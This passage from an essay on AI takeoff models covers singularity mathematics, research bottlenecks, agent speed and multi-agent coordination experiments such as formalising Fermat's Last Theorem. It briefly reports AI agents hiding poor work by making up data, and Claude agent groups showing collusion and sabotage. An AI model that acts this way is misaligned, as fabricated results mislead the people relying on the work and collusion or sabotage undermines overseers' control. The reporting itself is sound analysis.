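Solomonoff set k at 0.173 so that a purely human community would halve the cost of computing every four years. When the artificial scientists are as numerous as the human ones, c is 2 and the cost halves every two years. Cheaper computing then enlarges the community further, which makes the cost fall even faster. If each year's spending would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price (R = 1), c becomes infinite after about 4½ years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21½, only 17 years longer than at R = 1.

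He considered the middle case the relevant one. He guessed that by 2025 hardware equal to 10,000 human brains would cost $100 million, and supposed that someone would spend $10 million a year on it. Under his equations, the community would then take more than five years to double and nearly ten to grow tenfold, but only about one more year to reach a hundred times its original size. Companies now spend about 100,000 times as much on AI each year as he assumed. This spending does not test his model, because the model applies only once machines can do a computer scientist's whole job.

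Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid, and he thought the weak point here was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling steadily. That fall had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and his only reason to expect more of them was past performance. But he thought the community was very likely to grow a hundredfold, which would be as if relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear power, lasers and computers had all appeared in a single year.

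The roboticist Hans Moravec asked how much of this depends on computers improving exponentially. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models each addition to the world's knowledge as multiplying the speed of computers, as if each invention enhanced all the others. Computer speed then grows exponentially if humans add knowledge at a steady rate, but becomes infinite in finite time if computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed.

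Moravec then called his own assumption "surely too optimistic", because new inventions often make old ones obsolete and a growing stock of knowledge takes more computing to search. He tried weaker assumptions and found that growth is exponential if the world's computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge. To his surprise, there is still a singularity if computing power rises with the square of knowledge. That assumption is not far-fetched, since computing power would rise this way if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge.

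Four years later, Moravec (2003) located the boundary more precisely in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. If a quantity starts out growing at a rate of 100% a year, and its growth is proportional to some power of its size, it becomes infinite in a finite time whenever that power is greater than 1. This takes one year if the power is 2, ten years if it is 1.1, and a hundred years if it is 1.01.

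The same boundary appears when we count generations of machines. In the comparison below, the first generation takes two years, and each later one takes less time in proportion to its speed.

| Speed of the nth generation, compared with the first | Time for 10 generations | Time for 1,000 generations | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 years | 2,000 years | no limit |
| n times | 5.9 years | 15 years | no limit |
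| n² times | 3.1 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Doubles each time | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |

Moravec's refinement makes a speed explosion look easier to start, since the machines do not need regular doublings. But both men's models leave out several constraints that Forethought points out: Moore's law has needed more and more labour and capital to continue, computing has physical limits, and a new generation of chips takes time to produce. The labour model of a growing AI workforce accounts for the first constraint through its fishing-out effect. The time needed to produce chips turned out to matter more to the mathematics than people had noticed.

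### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter rounds

Most models of self-improvement use equations in which progress is continuous, so each tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. Real AI systems improve in rounds, because a new model cannot help with research until its training is finished. Ord compares this to audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, and the volume rises in steps of that length. In AI research, the length of a step, which Ord calls the generation time, can be months or years.

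Suppose each round takes six months, and let A be the capability of the AI. In every round the AI adds A² to A, so a system ten times as capable gains a hundred times as much. Over three years, A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and finally about 10 trillion. In the corresponding continuous equation, A reaches infinity after six months, when the AI that works in rounds has only reached 2.

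The total gain from the process in rounds never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. This remains true if the gains are larger, or if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, such as a day or a second.

Infinite growth therefore requires rounds that shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total length to stay finite. If the nth round takes 1/n years, a thousand rounds take 7.5 years and a million take 14.4. The total rises without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many rounds are over. If each round takes half as long as the last, they all finish within twice the length of the first. The size of the gains then hardly matters, since adding 1 in each round is enough to reach infinity, and so is adding 1/n in the nth round.

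Ord sums this up in what he calls the Singularity Theorem. When an AI improves in rounds, its capability becomes infinite by a certain date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about dividing a journey into infinitely many stages.
2. The gains add up to infinity.

Exceeding one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for missing the other. Ord gives two examples, worked out here with a first round of one year. They show that the conditions have little to do with speed as people would experience it. In the first, each round multiplies A by 2 to the power A, and the nth round takes 1/n years. The rounds shrink slightly too slowly for a singularity, yet A grows from 1 to a number with 620 digits in a little over two years. In the second, the nth round adds only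 1/n to A and takes 1/n^1.01 years, which does produce a singularity. A gains about 70 in the first 50 years and a little over 500 in the first 100, then becomes infinite within the next seven months.

The literal singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast the world would change. It was also not what Good had in mind. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* notes that his idea had more to do with how an explosion begins than with its extent or later speed. But Ord's theorem does correct models such as the labour model, whose infinity after 6.3 years comes from a continuous equation and would disappear if each round of research took at least a week. Measurements can mislead in the same way. If an AI's monthly growth rate rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%, the usual equations would suggest a vertical asymptote, but a process that continued this way would never reach one.

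Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a minimum. An AI might improve its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, in seconds. Improving the main stage of a model's training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The shortest loops affect only a small part of the system and would soon run out of improvements if the rest stayed the same. He therefore considers it plausible that growth would first accelerate as AIs took over the research and shortened generation times, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once these reached their minimum, and finally level off.

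Ord warns that none of this makes self-improvement safe. If AI sped up progress tenfold and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. A company three months ahead of its rival would have a lead equal to two and a half years at the old pace, and society would have a tenth of the time to learn from each new system before the next arrived. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times.

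### Steps that cannot be hurried

A simple calculation gives the same tenfold figure. Suppose 90% of the time in a research project is spent on thinking and 10% on steps that nobody can hurry, such as letting cells grow. An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast reduces the thinking from 90% of the original time to 0.09%. The waiting still takes 10%, so the project takes 10.09% of the original time and finishes 9.9 times as fast. Computer engineers call this reasoning Amdahl's law.

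| Share of time that cannot be hurried | Whole project, with thinking 10 times as fast | With thinking 1,000 times as fast | With instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 9.9 times | 500 times | 1,000 times |

Chalmers's being could do the Manhattan Project in one second only if the five years contained less than a second of unavoidable waiting.

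Waiting also sets a minimum generation time. If each round in the two-year doubling series includes 0.2 years of waiting, ten doublings take 5.6 years instead of 4. After that, each doubling takes about two and a half months for as long as doublings remain possible. The series no longer fits infinitely many doublings into a finite time, but progress is still ten times as fast as it was under human researchers.

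Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, argues against the Singularity in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, mainly on the grounds that experiments take time. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He quotes a scenario in which a new superhuman AI works out how proteins fold within hours, emails orders to laboratories, and within two days receives a set of proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine. Kelly predicts that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age by reading everything already published, because the necessary data do not exist yet. The experiments needed take days, months or years, since a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. He adds that physicists 1,000 times as smart as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles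 without a collider.

An AI could reduce the waiting in at least three ways, most obviously through simulation. Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and that a complete model of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. He added that someone has to check the model against reality, which takes as long as the real process does. He granted that simplified models help researchers find the most promising paths.

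That concession is more important than it seems, because a model can often leave out most of the detail and still give the right answer. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has since done something close to one step in the scenario Kelly mocked. It predicts the shapes of many proteins in minutes without simulating the motion of every atom, while laboratories could need months or years to work out one. But it learned to do this from some 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century.

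Running experiments in parallel and choosing them better can also save time. Suppose that one of 1,024 parts is faulty and each test takes a day. Someone who tests the parts one at a time may need 1,023 days. Someone who tests half of the remaining parts together each day needs ten days, and someone with 1,023 test benches needs one. Better choices and more equipment can reduce the number of tests that must be done one after another, but they can't shorten a single test that is slow in itself, such as a trial of whether a drug keeps patients well for two years.

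Kelly's argument is therefore sound against instant progress but much weaker against rapid progress. He says that AI would significantly accelerate discovery, and if that acceleration might be tenfold, his advice that "you can relax" does not follow.

AI research also involves waiting, even though its experiments are computations and don't depend on living cells. In an exchange on the Alignment Forum about METR's work, one participant passed on a developer's report that AI had made writing code three times as fast, and that the new bottleneck was waiting for experiments to run. Another guessed that coding three times as fast might raise the overall rate of progress by 30%. Those numbers fit the formula for waiting time if writing code is about 35% of the work. The exchange predates today's models and its evidence is second-hand, but it illustrates how quickly the part of a job that hasn't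 sped up comes to take most of the time.

### How fast current models work

Electronic circuits switch billions of times a second and neurons fire at most a few hundred times, but this doesn't mean that AIs think millions of times as fast as humans. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an older forum post, estimates that the leading language models of the time needed roughly 10¹¹ to 10¹² calculations for each token they wrote. The brain may do the equivalent of 10¹⁵ a second, enough to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. The post concludes that models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. This goes too far, because the comparison measures how much calculation a brain could do, and an AI could still finish a particular job sooner.

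Counting tokens gives a more direct comparison. A software developer writes in *Speed vs intelligence* that 100 to 200 tokens a second feels fast for a model in 2026 and anything under 50 feels slow. Epoch AI's estimate of human thought comes to about eight tokens a second, which would make a fast model 12 to 24 times as fast as a person. The ratio depends on how thought is defined. *Ultra Instinct* (2025) puts conscious human perception at 10 bits a second, or about one token, which would make the same model 100 to 200 times as fast. The developer also mentions a model that produces more than 10,000 tokens a second, but the most capable models may not be able to run that fast.

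Models lose much of this advantage when measured by finished work, because they use so many tokens. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for software work that takes a person an hour. At 100 to 200 tokens a second, that would take between eight minutes and nearly three hours, so the model could be anywhere from seven times as fast as the person to almost three times as slow.

Most direct comparisons fall towards the faster end of this range or beyond it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the group updates as new models appear, says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They take fewer actions, look things up less and often write a program in one go. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave 16 tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design to 48 freelance workers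 and four AI agents. The agents took 88.3% to 96.6% less time than an average worker, making them about 9 to 29 times as fast, and cost over 90% less. But their work was worse, and they sometimes hid this by making up data.

The gap in quality may be closing. *Buildrix* (2026) found that agents averaged 78 and engineers 84 on eight building-engineering tasks, with each agent attempt costing about a dollar or less. But the agents' speed advantage seems to shrink as tasks get harder. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, agents in METR's tests often beat people to the answer on simple, cheap tasks but fall behind as difficulty and budgets increase.

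Extra time does not reliably help the agents either. *BIABench* (2026) tested six of them on analyzing biological images and found no relation between how long an agent worked on a task and how well it did. The worst runs took a median of 21 minutes, while the reasonably successful ones took 10. Agents probably work longer when they are stuck, so these figures do not prove that more thinking is useless. They do suggest that running such an agent 1,000 times as fast would often only produce a wrong answer sooner.

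For now, a person usually has to check the result, which is another step that a faster model doesn't shorten. *GDPval* (2025) estimates how much time experts could save by having a model try a job first, reviewing the result, and doing the job themselves if it was not good enough. Suppose a job takes an expert an hour, the model needs five minutes, the review takes ten, and half of the results are acceptable. The job then takes 45 minutes on average. An instantaneous model would reduce this only to 40 minutes, whereas raising the share of acceptable results to 90% would reduce it to 21. Wang and colleagues saw an extreme case, in which human workers who used AI to automate their tasks took 17.7% longer, largely because of the time they spent checking and debugging.

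METR (2026) therefore cautions that the length of the tasks AIs can do is not enough alone to show how much they speed up research. The estimate also depends on how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the model and checking its output. Even that is becoming difficult to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* says that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, so the time each task takes no longer shows how much a developer gets done in a day.

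## Coordination: whether many ordinary minds add up to a better one

Unlike a single faster mind, a million copies of a mind have to explain their ideas to each other, divide the work and avoid duplicating it, so how much they achieve together depends on how well they coordinate. Human organisations have faced this problem for centuries, and Ramez Naam thinks their record is evidence against the Singularity.

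### Corporations as superhuman minds

Naam argues that corporations are already far more intelligent than any human and are trying to become more so, but that none has "achieved transcendence". His favourite example is Intel, whose processors helped design their successors without shortening the time between doublings.

Naam argues that if corporations surpass every human and no explosion follows, then surpassing humans is not sufficient to cause one. But there is more than one way to surpass a human. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing person or organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is a mind at least as fast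 as a human one and vastly better at thinking.

Intel is none of these. It surpasses individuals, since no engineer could design a modern processor alone, but it is not far beyond all existing organisations, and its employees think at human speed and with human intelligence. A much larger or much better coordinated group might behave differently.

Defenders of the Singularity reply that a group of AIs would have abilities that corporations lack. The simplest is the ability to copy the best performer, which a company cannot do with its best engineer. Hertling guesses that the world has at most a few thousand very strong human chess players, whereas millions of ordinary computers can run a program that beats them all.

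Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes other handicaps of human groups. Every new scientist spends many years learning what others already know, and no known training can produce more people like the most remarkable ones. People work for only part of the day. They communicate slowly, through speech and writing, and others have to rebuild each idea from a description. If minds could copy their thoughts directly, one could analyse a problem and pass its exact state of mind to a hundred others. Each could then explore a variation, and the group could merge the results. Such a group could also expand onto new hardware without recruiting or training anyone.

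Current AI agents have some of these abilities. Copies of a model start with all its skills, but they mostly share what they find through written messages, much as employees do.

But these handicaps may not be the main reason for Intel's steady pace. Yudkowsky points out that Intel spent about 17% of its sales on research, so it could have doubled its research staff, though not easily. Evidently it did not expect a doubled staff to produce new chips twice as fast. He infers that the company's most valuable future discoveries had to build on ones it had not yet made. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries from elsewhere. Copies of an AI would also have to make many of their discoveries in sequence.

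Science as a whole seems to follow the same pattern. Yudkowsky judges that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although there were far more scientists in the later period. Perhaps the problems became harder, or each discovery had to wait for the one before. In either case, adding more AIs to do research would also help little. But the cause may instead be human institutions and habits, which AIs need not share. Established scientists may hold up new ideas until they retire, and people may lose interest in ambitious work once a few colleagues have taken the leading roles. That would help explain why a ten-person startup can seem as innovative as a company of 10,000.

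Yudkowsky favours the institutional explanation, but he admits that the sociology of science is not his field and that he knows most sciences only from a distance. Thorstad's figures show that research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteenfold as spending grew, but not whether this was because ideas became harder to find or because the extra researchers got in each other's way. AI copies could avoid only the second problem.

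### Whether numbers can replace a better mind

Some critics of the collective route think that even perfect coordination would not be enough. In an argument Yudkowsky stages with himself, one side imagines a device that transfers skills directly between chimpanzees, so that the group can accumulate knowledge. Even with enough chimpanzees and a million years, the group would probably never understand linear algebra, because none of its members could form the concepts. In the same way, a billion human-level AIs might never reach ideas that a better mind would find easy.

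One possible answer is that humans, unlike chimpanzees, have crossed a threshold beyond which a mind can think about anything thinkable. Yudkowsky found this idea in a Greg Egan novel in which human-level minds run on fast computers but nobody has built a superintelligence, because there is nothing further to gain. He doubts this idea. Someone who cannot learn linear algebra could, with endless paper and patience, work by hand through every step of a program that simulated the mathematician John von Neumann, but would still not understand linear algebra.

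Yudkowsky concedes that every future technology people can imagine seems to be within the grasp of human abstraction. He does not regard this as strong evidence that greater abstraction would be useless, and he is right, since people could hardly imagine technologies beyond their grasp. But the concession matters for the loose sense of "Singularity", because if a large group of human-level minds took only a few years to develop every technology that humans can now imagine, the world would change beyond recognition, even if other technologies remained out of reach.

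Yudkowsky's other example is the chess game Garry Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against a World Team, in which more than 50,000 people took part at least once. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, another master advised it, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members did individually, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. By Yudkowsky's rough count, a brain with 10¹⁴ connections between neurons had beaten a group with 10¹⁸. He later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the evidence substantially. Most of the voters were also too weak to contribute much, so the game is a poor guide to how a team of 5,000 copies of Kasparov would have played.

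Yudkowsky attributes the result largely to communication. The parts of Kasparov's brain could exchange information quickly, while the members of the World Team had to persuade each other in words. If he is right, the difference between one good mind and many lesser ones is partly a matter of degree, because a brain also consists of many simple parts. By Thompson and colleagues' figures, ten copies of a chess program that pooled their computing perfectly would score about 80% against a single copy. But nobody knows how to pool the thinking of ten researchers that well.

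Even if lesser minds cannot replace a better one, they might be able to build it. Chimpanzees could not have designed humans, but natural selection produced humans without understanding anything. Likewise, an AI company does not need to think a better mind's thoughts to train it. The chimpanzee argument therefore shows at most that a group of human-level AIs would lack certain ideas. The group might still produce a successor that had them.

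### Culture as a slow collective intelligence

Human history is a much larger test of coordination. In a commentary on Chalmers's paper, Hanson argues that past trends, if they continue, would be enough to bring about what Chalmers predicts. Curing all diseases or ending poverty depends on the abilities of civilisation as a whole, not those of an isolated individual. For many mental tasks, Hanson writes, people today are already as far beyond their ancestors of 100,000 years ago as those ancestors were beyond a mouse. Average IQ scores in rich countries have also risen by about three points per decade, a trend called the Flynn effect. Hanson concludes that civilisation should reach superintelligence within a few centuries, and that this conclusion doesn't require a special argument about machines that design better machines.

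Chalmers replies that Hanson ignores how long such gains take. At three points a decade, IQ scores would rise by 90 points in 300 years, which would bring people to AI+ at best. Economic and cultural development may be more powerful, but Hanson says it took 100,000 years to produce a gain as large as the one from mouse to human. Chalmers says Hanson gives no argument for expecting a similar gain within centuries.

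Hanson's commentary offers a partial argument based on past growth rates. The population of foragers doubled about every 100,000 years and that of farmers about every 1,000, while the world economy has doubled about every 15 years over the past century. The farming population therefore grew 100 times as fast as the foraging population, and the industrial economy has grown nearly 70 times as fast as the farming population. Another jump of that size would reduce the doubling time to two or three months. But the trend does not show what would cause the jump. In *The Age of Em* the cause is brain emulation, which is a form of AI in Chalmers's sense, so Hanson's extrapolation may depend on AI even though it was meant to show that AI is unnecessary.

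Culture still gives the collective route some support. Human brains have changed little since the Stone Age, so most of the progress since then must have come from having more people and better ways of sharing and storing knowledge. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that going from no shared knowledge to a little brought most of the benefit, so that AIs that shared everything would gain relatively little more. He then asks why, in that case, the printing press was followed by gains that seem larger than those from speech or writing.

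### Experiments with small teams

Researchers can now test coordination directly by giving the same task to one AI agent and to a team. Early results from companies were encouraging. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a 2025 system in which a lead agent planned a search and sent several others to look for information in parallel. It outperformed a single agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests, but systems of this kind used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The number of tokens explained about 80% of the differences in performance, so much of the benefit may have come from extra computing rather than teamwork. Switching to a better model also improved performance more than doubling the number of tokens did, which fits Yudkowsky's view that better minds are hard to replace.

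Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, separated these effects by giving teams and single agents the same maximum number of reasoning steps in total. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. Each model worked alone and in four types of team:

- In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers together without comparing them.
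- In centralised teams, a coordinator handed out the work and checked it.
- In decentralised teams, all the agents discussed the task with each other.
- Hybrid teams had a coordinator and also allowed some direct discussion.

This produced 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. The average success rates are below, including some calculated here from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

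| Task | One agent | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line computing tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but teams with a coordinator did 81% better in financial analysis, and teams of independent agents did 70% worse in Minecraft.

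Records of the agents' work show why the results differed. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks of diorite in place and made the wall. A team split this into three jobs, but only the third was necessary, because the first agent researched the recipe and the second checked an inventory that all of them could already see. In financial analysis, a single agent worked through news and company filings one after another and ran out of steps before it had covered enough. A team could assign regulation, filings and business operations to different agents, and a coordinator combined their findings.

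Kim and colleagues concluded that teams tend to be counterproductive once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but this is only a rough guide. In office work, a single agent succeeded 63% of the time, and the best type of team still did slightly better. On command-line tasks, the single agent was well below the threshold, yet teams with a coordinator did much worse than it did. Six kinds of task are also too few to separate the effect of a high single-agent score from that of work that has to be done in order. The researchers' statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in performance, though it picked the best type of organisation in 87% of the cases held back for testing.

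Teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance, and hybrid teams used the most. Independent teams also spread mistakes, because nobody checked one agent's work before it went into the final answer. By a measure based on the agents' transcripts, independent teams amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for teams with a coordinator. The effect on results was far smaller, with teams failing only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

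These results are weaker evidence against copying than they first appear. The budget was fixed, so each member of a four-agent team had only a fraction of the steps that a single agent had. The experiment therefore tested whether it is better to divide a given amount of thinking among several minds, whereas a company with spare chips could add more minds and more thinking together. Extra steps might have helped some of the teams, though they would hardly have helped three agents to make a wall that one could make in three moves. The teams also had at most four members, and the models are now more than a year old. However, more capable models did better under every type of organisation, while the number of agents had no clear effect by itself, which favours quality over numbers.

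### Larger teams

Larger groups are harder to coordinate, as human managers know well. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks observed that adding people to a late project makes it later, partly because the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the number of people. A group of n members has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 agents form 6 pairs, 128 form 8,128, and 1,000 form 499,500. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the gains from adding agents levelled off or reversed as teams grew.

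Better organisation can postpone this. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes ScaleMAS, a system in which agents publish what they find in a shared store for others to build on, instead of messaging particular agents or waiting for instructions. With a small open model, performance kept improving up to 128 agents, while rival systems showed diminishing or negative returns. The paper attributes their decline to agents having to read an unlimited number of messages.

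The shared store also makes a group less dependent on any one member. When one agent failed at every step, the group scored about as well as the other members would have without it. In another test, agents dropped out at random and missed up to four steps in five on average. Findings stayed in the store, so returning agents could pick up the group's progress.

Finding bugs in software also seems to suit large teams. Le Fil IA's *Claude d'Anthropic peut désormais orchestrer jusqu'à 1 000 agents IA en parallèle* (2026), a machine-written French summary of a news article, reports a test in which Anthropic hid 70 bugs in a codebase. A single agent found at most 27, and a team consistently found 66. An agent can often spot a bug in one file without reading all the others, so each agent can search its own part. But a large team also does more reading in total, and the test does not separate the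 effect of this extra reading from any benefit of working together.

### A thousand agents on one proof

The most impressive results so far come from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it as code, usually in a language called Lean, so that a computer can check every step. This takes far longer than writing for human readers, who can fill in small gaps themselves.

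In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete formalisation of the theorem. According to TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, the company had expected the job to take several years, but its agents finished it in 11 days. They proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final version used 29,500 of them. People gave only occasional high-level guidance, though code from earlier attempts made up about 7% of the result.

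One of those attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. The problem was solved with Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which, so that agents can work at the same time without overwriting each other. The successful team had only dozens of agents, but they produced about 6 billion tokens. At Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 tokens for a day of human thought, that is about 100 working years. Tokens and thoughts are not really equivalent, but the comparison suggests that the agents saved time by working quickly and in parallel, not by needing less thought than people.

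Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described a second attempt with 1,000 agents, a newer model and general-purpose tools in place of Prove2Me. A Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), describes the attempt in detail.

Anthropic gave the agents the theorem and 59 intermediate results to prove, along with an outline of the standard approach and 47 smaller results from the September project. One agent led and the other 999 helped, but nobody told the leader how to organise them. Within ten minutes, the leader had set up a shared database with five tables for assigning work, publishing plans, exchanging notes, tracking subtasks and recording finished proofs. It then divided the 60 statements among groups of 16 or 17 agents.

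After 27 minutes the helpers had proved three statements and judged 47 others too hard for the time allowed. The leader postponed the hard ones and moved almost all the helpers to the remaining ten, which the team proved in about 70 minutes. Later the helpers began to create and claim subtasks without waiting for orders. Eventually the leader assigned about 750 helpers to the hardest part, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of being finished. They broke it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, and finished it after 28.4 hours. Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later.

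This is close to what defenders of the Singularity had in mind when they replied to Naam. No corporation can instantly hire 999 equally trained specialists and reassign nearly all of them half an hour later. The second proof was a seventh as long as the first, and the team needed about a third as many tokens.

The work took about a ninth of the time, but the larger team can't be credited with the whole improvement, because the agents also had a better model and results from the earlier project. For the same reason, one cannot estimate the duplication penalty by comparing the two projects. Judging by the token count, many agents were probably not fully occupied. Two billion tokens shared among 1,000 agents over 28.7 hours comes to about 19 tokens per second each, well below the 100 to 200 that a fast model can produce. Some agents may have been waiting for Lean to check their work, or for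 others to finish results they needed.

The company Axiom Math has formalised an even larger body of mathematics. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes how the company's agents translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages that mathematicians have been writing since 2005, into about 16 million lines of Lean. The staff imposed a loose hierarchy but did not dictate what every agent did, and the agents found tasks they could work on in parallel. Many results in the Stacks Project build on earlier ones, and the company was unsure at first whether the agents could keep every connection intact across so much code.

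Large teams can write ordinary software too. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo*, an engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to create a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days straight. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has its own core program, file storage, windows and network connection. If all the agents worked throughout, their combined working time was about 22 years.

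### What kinds of work divide well

Formalising mathematics is unusually easy to divide. Once the team has agreed on the exact wording of an intermediate result, one agent can use it while another is still proving it. Neither has to read the other's work, because Lean will accept any valid proof of that statement. The agents need to share only a list of statements and how they connect, which avoids most of the communication that makes large groups inefficient. Minecraft is harder to divide because each move depends on the one before it.

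The mathematicians had also divided up much of the work in advance. Wiles's proof was three decades old, and the agents in the second project started with 59 intermediate results that led to the theorem. The agents broke the hardest of these into thousands of pieces themselves, which shows skill at planning, but a proof was already known. A team trying to prove something new may choose intermediate results that are false or don't help prove the theorem, and hundreds of agents could then waste their time at once.

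Automatic checking matters just as much. In Kim and colleagues' independent teams, one agent's mistake could pass straight into the final answer. In a Lean project, the checker rejects a faulty proof before anyone builds on it, so even an unreliable agent does little harm. Since an agent needs to succeed only occasionally, a thousand attempts are much better than one. But Mereja reports that in the summer of 2026 a bug in Lean briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers.

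Without a reliable check, a thousand attempts leave someone with a thousand answers to compare. An operating system can be only partly checked. Anyone can see whether it starts, but a demonstration does not show whether it is secure or whether other programmers could maintain it. Some research has a clear test, such as designing an algorithm that must run faster than the existing one, and large teams should do well there. There is no such test for choosing which question deserves a year's work. The projects of 2026 provide little evidence that many ordinary minds can match a better one on tasks of that kind.

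Agents also cooperate less well when their roles are unclear. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that they work together efficiently when one can use another as a tool, sending it a well-defined request and getting back a result, but have trouble dealing with each other as long-lived equals with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage, even though copies of a single model don't have their own careers to protect, as employees do. By contrast, the thousand agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem had a leader, a common goal and a checker whose results they could not dispute.

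## The view that more thinking is not enough

Formalising a proof takes little besides thinking and computers. Most research also needs equipment, materials or experiments, and much of the economy runs on physical work. Some economists and AI researchers therefore think that people arguing over better algorithms and more minds are overlooking the main constraint. They argue that neither will bring a takeoff if some other input is a bottleneck, meaning that its scarcity limits progress however much thinking is added.

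*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists five inputs whose shortage could slow AI research. One is human labour, if AIs can do only part of the work, and another is data. The other three are computing power for running experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them among these uses, so each extra copy of an AI researcher leaves fewer chips for experiments.

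### Substitutes and complements

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, who each have one idea a month, and enough computing power to test 100 ideas a month. If an idea is worthless until someone tests it, hiring 900 more researchers achieves nothing, because the laboratory still tests only 100 ideas. Economists call such inputs perfect complements. Suppose instead that the laboratory learns as much from a month of one researcher's careful thought as it does from an experiment. With 100 researchers it learns 200 things a month, and with 1,000 it learns 1,100, so its progress is 5.5 times as fast. Labour and computing are then perfect substitutes.

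Real research lies somewhere in between. A laboratory with 1,000 ideas would test the 100 most promising, which already replaces some computing with thought. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero for perfect complements and infinite for perfect substitutes. If labour and computing have equal weight and both start at 1, the usual formula is:

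research effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The following figures show how much research effort grows when labour increases and computing stays the same.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
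| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | no limit |

Whenever σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that depends on both σ and the weight of computing. With σ at 0.7, unlimited labour multiplies research effort by 25 if computing has a quarter of the weight, by 5 if it has half, and by 2 if it has three quarters.

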